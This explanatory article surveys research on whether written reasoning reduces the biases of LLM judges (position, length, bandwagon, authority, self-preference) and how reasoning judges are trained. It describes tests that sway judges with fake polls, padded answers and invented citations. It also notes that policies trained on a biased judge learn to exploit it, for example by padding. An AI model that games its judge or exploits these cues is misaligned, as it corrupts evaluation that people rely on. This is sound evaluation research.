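# Does reasoning before scoring make LLM judges less biased?

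## How LLM judges reason and how their bias is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades what other models write. It reads a question and one or more answers, then gives a verdict, which is either a score or a choice of the better answer. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most of what a chatbot writes has no answer key that a simple program could check it against. A verdict should depend only on the quality of the answers, but actual verdicts also shift with the order of the answers, their length, or a remark that most people prefer one of them. Researchers call these shifts biases.

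Many LLM judges now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and researchers disagree about how this affects their biases. Some report that reasoning reduces the biases, others find the same biases in judges that reason, and some argue that reasoning adds new ones. They disagree partly because "reasoning" covers several different setups and "bias" covers several ways of measuring it, so both terms need defining first.

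### What a judge does and where its verdicts go

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), separates three judging formats. A pointwise judge scores one answer alone, say from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks one or declares a tie. A listwise judge ranks a longer list. Li and colleagues warn that the formats can disagree. For example, a judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet pick the second when it sees them side by side. Most bias tests use pairs, partly because position bias can only appear when a judge sees at least two answers.

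Many of the verdicts are used in benchmarks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Results like these made it acceptable to rank models by an LLM's verdicts.

Judges' verdicts are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge replaces the people whose preferences would otherwise guide training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried two versions in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In the standard version, the judge labels pairs of answers, a second model learns from those labels to assign rewards, and the policy, meaning the model in training, learns to increase its reward. In the direct version, the judge scores each of the policy's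 answers from 1 to 10, and the rescaled score is the reward. Bias does more harm here than on a leaderboard, where it ranks some models too high, because a biased judge repeatedly rewards the policy for the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues warn that the resulting policies may amplify the bias.

### Four ways to get a judge to reason

The oldest way to make an LLM judge reason is a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the model to write out its reasons before its verdict. It works with any model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues first asked the model to explain which of two candidates was better, then appended that explanation to the original prompt and read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its next word.

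Some models have a thinking mode, a switch that turns the reasoning trace (the text a model writes between reading its input and giving its answer) on or off without changing the weights. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, used one model family with this switch, InternVL3.5, and one without it, Qwen3-VL, which comes in separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" variants. The switch isolates the effect of the trace better, because a difference in verdicts between separate variants might come from the extra training that produced the Thinking variant rather than from the trace.

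A third kind of judge is a general reasoning model used without further training. Its developers trained it to produce a long reasoning trace before any answer, and the user gives it a grading prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models as judges and described three of them, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, as "thinking-architecture" models.

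Finally, developers can train a model specifically to reason as a judge, usually by reinforcement learning, so that it can supply the reward when another model trains. The result is a reasoning reward model, such as RM-R1. *RubricBench* (2026) lists RM-R1 among generative reward models, separately from ordinary prompted judges such as GPT-4o-mini. Such training can also target bias directly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Whitehouse and colleagues reward a judge both for correct verdicts and for verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap positions.

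A conventional reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number without writing any text. It is trained to score answers that people preferred higher than answers they rejected. All four kinds of reasoning judge write text before giving a verdict, so a reader can inspect the stated reasons, but a mistake in the text can carry over into the verdict.

### Five biases and how testers provoke them

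Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe a general method for testing bias. The tester takes a prompt that the judge has already answered, changes something irrelevant to quality, asks again and compares the two verdicts. The change may be to an answer (a fake citation, some padding) or to the instructions (an invented opinion poll). It must leave the answer just as correct, but be noticeable enough to sway a susceptible judge. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had earlier tested two of the biases below by planting the same sort of sentence.

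| Bias | What the judge does | How testers inject it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Favours an answer because of its place in the prompt | Show the same two answers again in swapped order |
| Length, or verbosity | Favours a longer answer beyond what its content earns | Have another model pad one answer without adding information |
| Bandwagon | Shifts toward the supposed majority's choice | Add "85% believe that System Star is better" (Koo and colleagues) |
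| Authority | Shifts toward an answer that cites a source or an expert | Attach an invented book reference with author, year and page (Ye and colleagues) |
| Distraction | Changes its verdict because of an irrelevant sentence | Mention that one system likes to eat oranges and apples (Koo and colleagues) |

Two studies can show a judge the same fake poll and still measure bandwagon bias differently. Koo and colleagues count a judge as biased whenever it chooses the answer the poll favors, and compare how often this happens with a random-choice baseline of about 25%. But the judge may choose that answer because it is better. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the poll.

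They also ran each unmodified prompt a second time, because a judge that samples its words at random will sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt. GPT-4o repeated its verdict 92.5% of the time on their preference data. It kept its verdict 77.6% of the time when the answers were swapped, and 79.1% with the fake poll. About 22 in 100 verdicts changed with the order, but seven or eight of those might have changed anyway. Studies that report only how often verdicts stay the same under modified prompts overstate the bias by a similar amount, unless they remove the randomness.

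Length bias is awkward to measure because longer answers are often better, as they contain more of what the question asked for. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary answers, and found less than 0.011 for each of their 21 judges. This suggests that length bias has almost gone, though so low a correlation is slightly odd if longer answers are often better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instead had a model make the worse answer wordier on purpose. Judges with thinking switched off then kept their verdicts only about 74% of the time on average, and length was the bias that hurt them most. The two studies used different models, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. The correlation shows whether length sways a typical comparison, while deliberate padding shows whether the judge can be exploited,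 which matters because training a policy on the judge's scores rewards any padding that raises them.

### Accuracy, consistency and the direction of the lean

Accuracy compares the judge's verdicts with a reference, which may be a human preference or an objectively correct answer:

accuracy = verdicts that match the reference ÷ all verdicts

The formula makes judges look better than they are, because two graders who picked at random would also agree some of the time. Norman and colleagues therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.51. With two evenly balanced options, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, so some of the gap between 84.9% and 0.51 probably comes from ties, which the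 raw figure leaves out.

Consistency needs no reference at all. It asks whether a verdict survives a change that ought not to matter:

consistency = pairs whose verdict holds after the change ÷ all pairs

Ye and colleagues call this quantity the robustness rate. They use "consistency rate" for agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, which Norman and colleagues call test-retest reliability.

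For position there is a further question, namely which way the judge leans. When a verdict reverses after a swap, the judge has picked the same place twice, either the first place both times or the second place both times. Counting the two kinds separately gives a signed position preference:

signed position preference = (reversals favouring the first answer − reversals favouring the second) ÷ all pairs

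Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders, with no ties, and picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs. Its consistency is 70%. If it picks whichever answer comes first in 24 of the other 30 pairs and whichever comes second in 6, its signed preference is (24 − 6) ÷ 100, or 18 points toward the first position. If those 30 pairs split 15 to 15, consistency is still 70% but the signed preference is zero. The inconsistency then shows no net position bias and looks more like indecision between answers of similar quality.

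Small tests need some care because chance alone can produce a lean. A fair coin tossed 30 times would give a split as lopsided as 24 to 6, in either direction, only about once in 700 attempts, so a 24-to-6 lean is almost certainly real. A split of 18 to 12 would give a preference of 6 points, but a fair coin often produces a split that uneven.

Many published figures are unsigned, so they don't show which position the judge favored. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls its inconsistency rate positional bias, and reports 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct. Norman and colleagues report the distance between 50% and the first position's share of wins over both orders. If there are no ties, this is half the absolute value of the signed preference. In the example, 70 stable pairs give the first position one win each and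 24 pairs give it two, which makes 118 wins out of 200, or 59%. The distance from 50% is 0.09, and doubling it gives the 18 points. By the same conversion, the score of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash is a preference of 25 points, and the score of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less than half a point. Norman and colleagues had predicted that all three thinking-architecture models would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038.

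When a judge gives graded scores, whether reasoning is found to reduce position bias can depend on which average is used. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured the gap between a judge's scores when the same two responses were shown in each order. It reported both the average gap and the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large shifts. Removing the chain of thought always reduced the average squared gap, even where it increased the average gap.

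The sign of a position bias matters because it differs between judges, and even between tests of the same judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model favoured the second position in 273 of its 329 order-driven verdicts and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position in 794 cases and the first in one. Position bias therefore does not seem to be a fixed trait of a model, since it also depends on the task and the prompt.

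A judge whose overall lean is near zero can still have position bias on individual questions. GPT-4.1-mini, the other model in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, a split that chance could easily explain. But 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position effect when tested individually. The model favoured the first answer on some questions and the second on others, so these effects partly cancelled out overall.

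### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Consistency measures only whether a judge picks the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100% for consistency and has no position preference, but its accuracy is just the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better. A judge that relies on the same false fact in both orders does just as well on consistency.

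In the 100-pair example, the judge's consistency puts only loose limits on its accuracy. If exactly one answer in each pair is right, each of the 30 reversals gives one correct verdict and one wrong one, which makes 30 correct verdicts of the 200 total. The 70 stable pairs add 140 correct verdicts if the judge is right on all of them, and none if it is wrong on all of them. Its accuracy over the two orders can therefore be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

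A judge can be highly repeatable and still be biased. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly but fail every test that swaps the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both judges scored at least 0.95 for test-retest reliability, yet their position bias exceeded 0.10.

Position bias has a mechanical remedy. Zheng and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and award a win only if the same answer wins both times; otherwise they record a tie. This requires twice as many judge calls and discards some verdicts. No similar fix works for length bias, because a padded answer is just as long in either position.

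### Early history: MT-Bench and RLAIF in 2023

The judges in these first studies are long out of date, and their scores are of historical interest only. The designs have lasted better.

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two very similar answers to each of MT-Bench's opening questions, then asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, favoured the first answer in 30% and favoured the second in 5%, a net preference of 25 points for the first. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and favoured the first answer by about 49 points. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% and favoured the first by 75 points. When the researchers renamed the two assistants, Claude-v1 instead favoured the second answer by about 17 points, so much of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant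 A". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the test was severe, because the answers were so similar that even people sometimes saw no difference between them.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for length bias with a "repetitive list" attack. GPT-4 rephrased the list items in 23 answers that contained a numbered list, without adding information, and the rephrased items were placed in front of the originals. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

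In the position test, Zheng and colleagues' default prompt told the judge to ignore the answers' order and length, compare the two answers, and write a short explanation before its verdict. By a loose definition, then, the first judges to show position bias were reasoning judges. (A longer prompt, for mathematics and logic questions, had the judge solve the problem first.) A later study's "non-reasoning" baseline may therefore be a judge that writes nothing before its verdict or one that writes a paragraph, and the apparent effect of reasoning will depend on which.

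The RLAIF study, first circulated in 2023, came closer to testing the effect of a rationale. Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2's labels agreed with human preferences when the model was asked for reasons and when it was not. Under the simplest prompt, asking for reasons raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmlessness. Under a more detailed prompt, the gains were only 0.6 points on summaries and 0.2 on helpfulness, with no gain on harmlessness.

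Those gains are in accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured position bias only in judges that wrote a rationale. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, the large version of PaLM 2 still picked the same position for 18% of pairs, the small version for 21% and the extra-small version for 56%. In those cases, the large version nearly always picked the first summary and the two smaller ones the second. Position bias can therefore survive a written explanation, but these results do not show whether the explanation reduced it.

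## The case that reasoning makes judges less biased

If a judge must give its verdict without writing anything first, it has to compare the two answers in the single pass of computation that produces the verdict. Two long solutions to a mathematics problem are hard to check that way, whereas length, order and a remark about what most people prefer are easy to pick up. People who hold this view argue that when the judge can't work out which answer is right, it relies on these surface cues.

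A reasoning trace lets the judge record intermediate results and use them in its verdict. For example, the judge can redo a calculation from the first answer and note that the third line is wrong. If the prompt asks for both accuracy and clarity, the judge can assess them one at a time. It can also note that a sentence about an assistant's hobbies is irrelevant to the question.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues argue in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* that judges that don't reason before scoring rely on surface cues when a comparison is hard, and that reasoning helps a judge ignore the length and order of the answers. They infer this from the judges' verdicts rather than from an analysis of the reasoning traces. NeurIPS lists the paper as *How Far Can SLMs Go Without 'Thinking' in the LLM-as-a-Judge Paradigm?* (SLMs are small language models).

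### Switching thinking on and off in Qwen3

Jayarao and colleagues tested three small models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, giving each the same prompt with its thinking mode on and off. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse answer to each question. Its four subsets are Chat, Chat Hard (where the difference is subtle), Safety, and Reasoning, which consists of programming and mathematics. Each model compared every pair in both orders.

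Thinking raised average accuracy across the four subsets by about ten points at every model size, from 52.0% to 62.0% for the smallest model, 67.6% to 77.9% for the middle one and 79.1% to 89.7% for the largest. For the 4B model, thinking took 1.82 times the computation of a direct verdict. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took 8.16 times the computation.

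That comparison, which the researchers emphasise, somewhat favours thinking, because worked examples required the most computation of the alternatives. Adding a written rubric improved results by 4.9 points with about 1.3 times the computation. Adding a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved them by 6.2 points with about 1.4 times the computation, which presumably excludes the computation used to write the reference. Thinking still had the highest average, but a developer could get roughly half of its benefit from a better prompt.

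For the bias tests, the researchers sampled 1,000 RewardBench items and used only the 4B model. They either swapped the answers or inserted a sentence. One sentence claimed that 90% of people preferred a given assistant. Others identified the assistant as "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", assigned it to a demographic group, or described its volunteer work at an animal shelter. To test for length bias, they had a second model pad the worse answer. The first two columns of figures give the average share of verdicts that stayed the same, and the last two show where the change came from.

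| Cue | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change on Reasoning | Average change on the other subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 83.36% | 91.27% | +20.0 | +3.9 |
| Bandwagon | 86.55% | 91.77% | +11.1 | +3.3 |
| Named identity | 91.20% | 93.24% | +10.1 | −0.6 |
| Demographic group | 87.80% | 93.19% | +11.6 | +3.3 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.19% | 93.76% | +12.2 | +2.0 |
| Length | 73.86% | 83.48% | +6.8 | +12.4 (Chat Hard only) |

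Consistency rose on average for every cue, but for every cue except length, more than half of the rise came from the Reasoning subset. On ordinary Chat pairs, position consistency was 95.25% both with and without thinking. This is roughly what we would expect if the argument is right, since a reasoning trace helps most where there is something definite to check. But we would see the same pattern if the judge had simply become better at programming and mathematics.

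Some of the rise may also come from less noise. Both modes sampled their words at random, with slightly different settings, and the bias table has no row for repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, the control that Ye and colleagues used. If thinking makes Qwen3's verdicts more repeatable in general, consistency will rise for every cue even if the judge is no better at ignoring it.

With thinking on, the judge was less affected by length, but it still changed 28% of its Chat Hard verdicts when the worse answer was made wordier, compared with 41% with thinking off.

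### Where thinking did not help

The only noticeable declines in the table are in the named-identity test, where consistency fell from 97.74% to 96.94% on Chat and from 85.68% to 83.69% on Chat Hard. If the 1,000 items were spread evenly over the subsets, the larger decline is about five verdicts, which could easily be due to chance.

Safety is a more serious exception. On that subset, the 4B model reached 95.34% accuracy with a rubric and no thinking, against 87.70% with thinking and no rubric. Worked examples and a reference answer also beat thinking there. For the 1.7B model, thinking added a tenth of a point on Safety, while the rubric added almost 13. Jayarao and colleagues explain that verdicts on safety depend on a policy. Their rubrics specify what a correct refusal contains, penalise hedging, and cover wrongful refusals of harmless requests. Taking criteria one by one helps less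 when the prompt doesn't supply them, because a judge can't discover which policy the developer wants by examining the two answers.

Reasoning also helps only if the model is capable enough to check an answer. With thinking on, the smallest model scored 46.6% on Chat Hard and 48.1% on Safety, slightly worse than guessing. The rubric didn't help, and lowered its Safety score to 44.0%.

Thinking also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the 4B model was right only with thinking on 22.5% of items and right only without it on 4.0%. On Chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The researchers therefore suggest using direct verdicts for easy comparisons and thinking for hard ones. In a smaller test in 23 languages, thinking similarly raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5% but barely changed accuracy on Chat.

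### Spending more computation on evaluation

If reasoning reduces bias by improving a judge's checking, more checking should at least make the judge more accurate. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Each judge had to find the first paragraph containing an error and was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

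DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, scored 75.5 when it wrote one trace about the whole solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model more than twice as large, scored 61.2 with a chain of thought. When Kim and colleagues had the reasoning model judge each step in a separate call, its score rose to 78.6. Repeating those calls and taking the majority verdict raised it to 82.8. Separate calls also helped ordinary models, raising Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 45.0 to 60.0. This suggests that a judge does better when it considers the parts of a problem separately.

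A judge can also become good at this task without writing out its reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to score the steps of a solution directly, reached 73.5. A reasoning model of the same size scored 54.5 with a single trace and 64.8 with separate calls for each step. It reached about the same score, 73.7, only when the researchers combined separate calls with majority voting.

The extra computation also helped judges choose among candidate answers. In best-of-N sampling, one model writes N answers and a judge picks the best. With the same total compute, reasoning judges choosing among 8 answers beat direct judges choosing among 64 by 4.3 to 6.6 points.

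These are all gains in accuracy. They make it more plausible that a reasoning trace improves checking, but a judge can find more errors and still favor the longer answer whenever it finds none.

### Reasoning and self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote itself. It is hard to separate from good judgement, because a strong model's own answer often is the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, got round this with questions that have checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). They took the cases in which the judge had answered wrongly and a rival model correctly, and measured

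harmful self-preference = cases in which the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ all such cases

This measure is an average over comparisons with seven rival models. Without reasoning, the strongest judges often scored worst on it. Qwen2.5-72B made few mistakes on MATH500, but it preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then compared three amounts of reasoning in five models. The judge gave its verdict as a single letter, or wrote a short chain of thought first, usually of 100 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the longest reasoning, they substituted a version of the same base model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Averaged over the five models, harmful self-preference fell at each stage:

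| Task | No reasoning | Short chain of thought | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 11% |

It also fell at each stage for all five models on every task. The first drop is the cleaner evidence, because the weights and the judge's own answers stayed the same. The long-reasoning judges had been trained further and were judging new answers of their own, so they had made different mistakes.

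Harmful self-preference can fall without the judge finding the right answer, because ties also lower it. Judges could declare a tie, and the researchers also recorded one when a judge's choice reversed with the order of the answers. Some of the underlying percentages also rest on very few cases, since good models seldom fail where weak ones succeed.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question whether such figures measure self-preference. A judge that got a problem wrong may fail to recognise the right answer, whichever model wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

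Roytburg and colleagues also applied the control to judges with a chain of thought. For the same five models and three tasks, the controlled figure was lower with a chain of thought in 11 of 15 comparisons and higher in 4, which is more favorable to reasoning than their description of the effect as inconsistent. On MMLU it fell for all five judges. Three of the four increases were on MATH500, where the figure for Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. However, the MATH500 results without reasoning rest on only 24 to 129 wrong answers per judge, and those with reasoning on 102 to 198, so the two sets of cases differ. The evidence that reasoning helps a judge reject its own mistakes is fairly good, but it is much less certain whether reasoning also weakens a judge's preference for its own writing.

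### What the view predicts

If reasoning reduces bias by giving a judge better evidence than surface cues, then turning on thinking mode should make its verdicts more consistent for every kind of cue. The gain should remain after researchers subtract the verdicts that change when the same prompt is rerun. It should be large where the judge can check an answer and small where the choice is a matter of taste, as it was for Qwen3 on Reasoning and Chat. When a judge resists a fake poll, its trace should show it examining the answers, and cutting the trace off before that point should bring the bias back.

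The view would be weaker if reasoning judges were swayed as easily as matched judges that don't reason. It would also be weaker if reasoning traces cited the poll or an answer's length as a reason for the verdict, because the judge would then be using its reasoning to justify the cue. The strongest evidence against the view would be a cue that sways judges more when they reason, because the argument doesn't explain why checking the answers would make a judge more sensitive to something irrelevant.

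## How judges are trained to reason, and how they do on bias tests

The judges in the Qwen3 experiments were general-purpose models with thinking switched on. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to reason as judges, mostly by reinforcement learning. This training could reduce bias by making a judge better at checking answers, so that it relies less on surface cues in general. Developers could also target a particular bias by including examples of it in the training data or rewarding the judge for resisting it. Either approach would reduce the bias measured by a test, and only some experiments can distinguish between them.

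### A single training step

The older method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a judge learns to imitate verdicts and explanations that people or a stronger model wrote. Reinforcement learning needs only the right verdict, so nobody has to write example reasoning or grade the judge's reasoning. Training starts with a question, two answers and a label marking the better one. The judge writes several reasoning traces about the same pair, each ending in a verdict, and a simple program rewards the traces whose verdict matches the label. The training algorithm then adjusts the judge's weights to make the better-rewarded traces more likely and the others less likely.

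Most of these projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each trace with the others written about the same pair:

advantage of a trace = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge writes four traces and three reach the right verdict. With a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right trace gets an advantage of about 0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If only one trace had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success on a hard pair gets more weight than a routine one. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the judge and penalises it for drifting far from its starting model.

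If all four traces reach the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from that pair. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) dropped such pairs while training a judge of creative writing in *Writing-Zero*. Late in training they were discarding more than 95% of their samples, and they stopped early because of the cost.

The advantage applies equally to every word of a trace. A trace that reaches the right verdict because one answer "is more detailed" is reinforced as strongly as one that reaches it by identifying a mistake in the other answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes this as a credit assignment problem, since the only reward comes at the end of the trace. This training therefore reinforces whatever reasoning produces verdicts that match the labels, which can include reasoning about length if longer answers are usually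 labeled the winner.

### Four trained judges

The best-known reasoning judges of 2025 differ mainly in their data and rewards.

| Judge | Starting model | Training data | Reward | Measure against bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B and 7B | 100,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 | Up to 4.2 points for format, picking the right answer and matching GPT-4's scores | Prompt warns against order, length and style |
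| Reward Reasoning Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 32B | About 420,000 pairs, from existing preference data, GPT-4o's labels and questions with checkable answers | +1 for the right answer, −1 otherwise | Prompt warns against order and length |
| RM-R1 | Versions include DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | Reasoning traces to imitate, then labelled pairs | Matching the label | None in the reward |
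| J1 | Llama, 8B and 70B | Labelled pairs | Right verdict, and the same verdict after a swap | The swap term in the reward |

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to score each answer from 1 to 10, using an unusually detailed reward. If GPT-4 gave two answers 8 and 5, a judge that gives them 9 and 5 earns 3.8 points: 1 for correct formatting, 2 for preferring the same answer as GPT-4, 0.6 for coming close to GPT-4's scores, and 0.2 for separating the answers at least as widely as GPT-4 did. A judge that gives them 5 and 8 gets −0.5. Because the labels come from GPT-4, they contain its biases, and the reward encourages the judge to reproduce them.

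On PandaLM, a test with human labels, the 7B version of JudgeLRM agreed with people on 78.3% of comparisons. Its starting model agreed on 64.0% before training and 73.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The researchers also sorted the questions into five categories and had a model estimate what share of each needed reasoning to judge. JudgeLRM's advantage over the fine-tuned version grew steadily with that share, from zero in the category where 7% of questions needed reasoning to about 4.5 points where 29% did. Five categories are few, but Qwen3 showed the same pattern when its thinking was switched on.

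*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a much simpler reward and includes a control, DirectJudge, which has the same starting model and training data but gives its verdict without reasoning. At 32B, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's mathematics and programming questions, against 90.9% for DirectJudge. On Chat Hard it scored 81.1%, four points below DirectJudge, and overall the two were less than a point apart. These figures measure accuracy on unmodified answers, so they provide little direct evidence about bias, but they suggest that learning to reason again helps mostly on questions whose answers can be checked.

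RM-R1 first learns to imitate high-quality reasoning traces and then trains with reinforcement learning, according to *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). On some questions, it also works out its own solution before comparing the answers. J1, built by Whitehouse and colleagues, is the only one of the four judges trained with a reward aimed at a bias.

### What the reward can correct

Telling a judge in its prompt to ignore the order of the answers does little to prevent position bias, since the early judges that failed Zheng and colleagues' swap test had much the same instruction. The training reward has more influence. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% of the available reward if it is shown each pair once in a random order, because the better answer comes first half the time, but it gets none if it is rewarded only for being right in both orders.

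The same holds for milder habits. Imagine a judge that can't tell the answers apart and picks the first one with probability *p*. Its chance of being right under the two rewards is:

one random order: ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

both orders: *p*(1 − *p*)

Under the first reward, *p* makes no difference, so training doesn't directly discourage position bias. Under the second, a judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time earns the reward 9% of the time, and one that picks it half the time earns it 25% of the time. The second reward therefore discourages position bias even in a judge that hasn't yet learned to recognise the better answer. The judge's verdicts must vary somewhat, though, because GRPO has nothing to compare if every attempt earns zero. Position bias can still fall under the first reward, but only indirectly, as the judge learns to base more of its verdicts on the content of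 the answers.

Neither reward corrects a bias toward longer answers. If the longer answer is the better one in 60% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks it gets the reward on 60% of pairs, whether the reward requires a correct verdict in one order or in both. Guessing would earn less, so training could even teach a weak judge to prefer longer answers.

Liang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for J1's approach. They tested judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, and counted a judge as correct only if it picked the right answer in both orders. J1's 8B version scored 42.0%, while a Llama-3.1-8B judge they trained with an ordinary reward for matching the label scored 30.2%. But the two judges learned from different data, so the swap term may account for only part of the gap.

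### Position bias before and after training

Ordinary rewards did make JudgeLRM more consistent. When Chen, Hu and colleagues swapped the answers, the untrained 7B model kept its verdict on 77.1% of pairs and JudgeLRM kept it on 84.5%. All of the improvement came from fewer reversals that favoured the first answer, which fell from 13.0% of pairs to 5.4%. Reversals that favoured the second answer barely changed, going from 9.9% to 10.1%. The researchers describe JudgeLRM as more balanced, which is true of its consistency but not of its net preference, which moved from 3.0 points toward the first answer to 4.7 points toward the second.

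Jia and colleagues tracked their writing judge's position bias during training. They started with Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no previous training as an assistant, and first trained it to imitate reasoning traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only pairs that it had judged correctly in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples with each pair shown in both orders. Although the examples were balanced by order, the new judge favoured the later answer after this stage.

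Reinforcement learning then corrected most of the lean. The training pairs had the better answer first half the time, and with an ordinary reward for the right verdict, the share of verdicts for the first answer moved gradually toward 50%. The researchers also tried a position correction, which gives less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position has more verdicts in the current batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first answer, a correct verdict for the first answer counts 0.8 times as much as usual and a correct verdict for the second counts 1.2 times. The correction made the share vary less from batch to batch, but the average moved toward 50% even without it.

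An even split can still hide position bias on individual pairs, and the judge was not very accurate. On Jia and colleagues' two writing tests it chose the better answer 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, while a conventional reward model that they had trained on more data managed 64.7% and 62.8%. So the lean shrank in a judge that often couldn't tell which text was better. (They went on to use it as the reward for training a writing model.)

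*ConsistRM* compares an ordinary reward with one that favours agreement among a judge's own traces. Its judges write a critique of the two answers before giving a verdict, and they train without human labels. For each pair, the judge writes eight traces, and their verdicts count as votes. If six votes are for the second answer and two for the first, the average vote is (6 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.5 toward the second. The method adds this to the average of the labels it gave the pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. Traces that match this label score 1 point, and the others score −1. Matching traces can score another 0.1 if their critiques closely resemble those of the other traces.

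Liang and colleagues compared this with GRPO on human labels, using the same 4B Qwen3 model. Averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, accuracy in both orders rose from 59.9% to 61.3% with human labels, a gain of 1.4 points, and to 65.2% with the consistency rewards, a gain of 5.3. They call these improvements in consistency, but the measure also rises when a judge simply gets more questions right. For RewardBench, their ordinary accuracy figures help to separate the two:

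| Qwen3-4B on RewardBench | Ordinary accuracy | Right in both orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 8.9 |
| GRPO on human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 8.6 |
| Consistency rewards | 80.3% | 74.2% | 6.1 |

Training with human labels raised both kinds of accuracy by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changed. Training with the consistency rewards shrank that difference by almost a third, which means the judge became less sensitive to order, at least on this benchmark.

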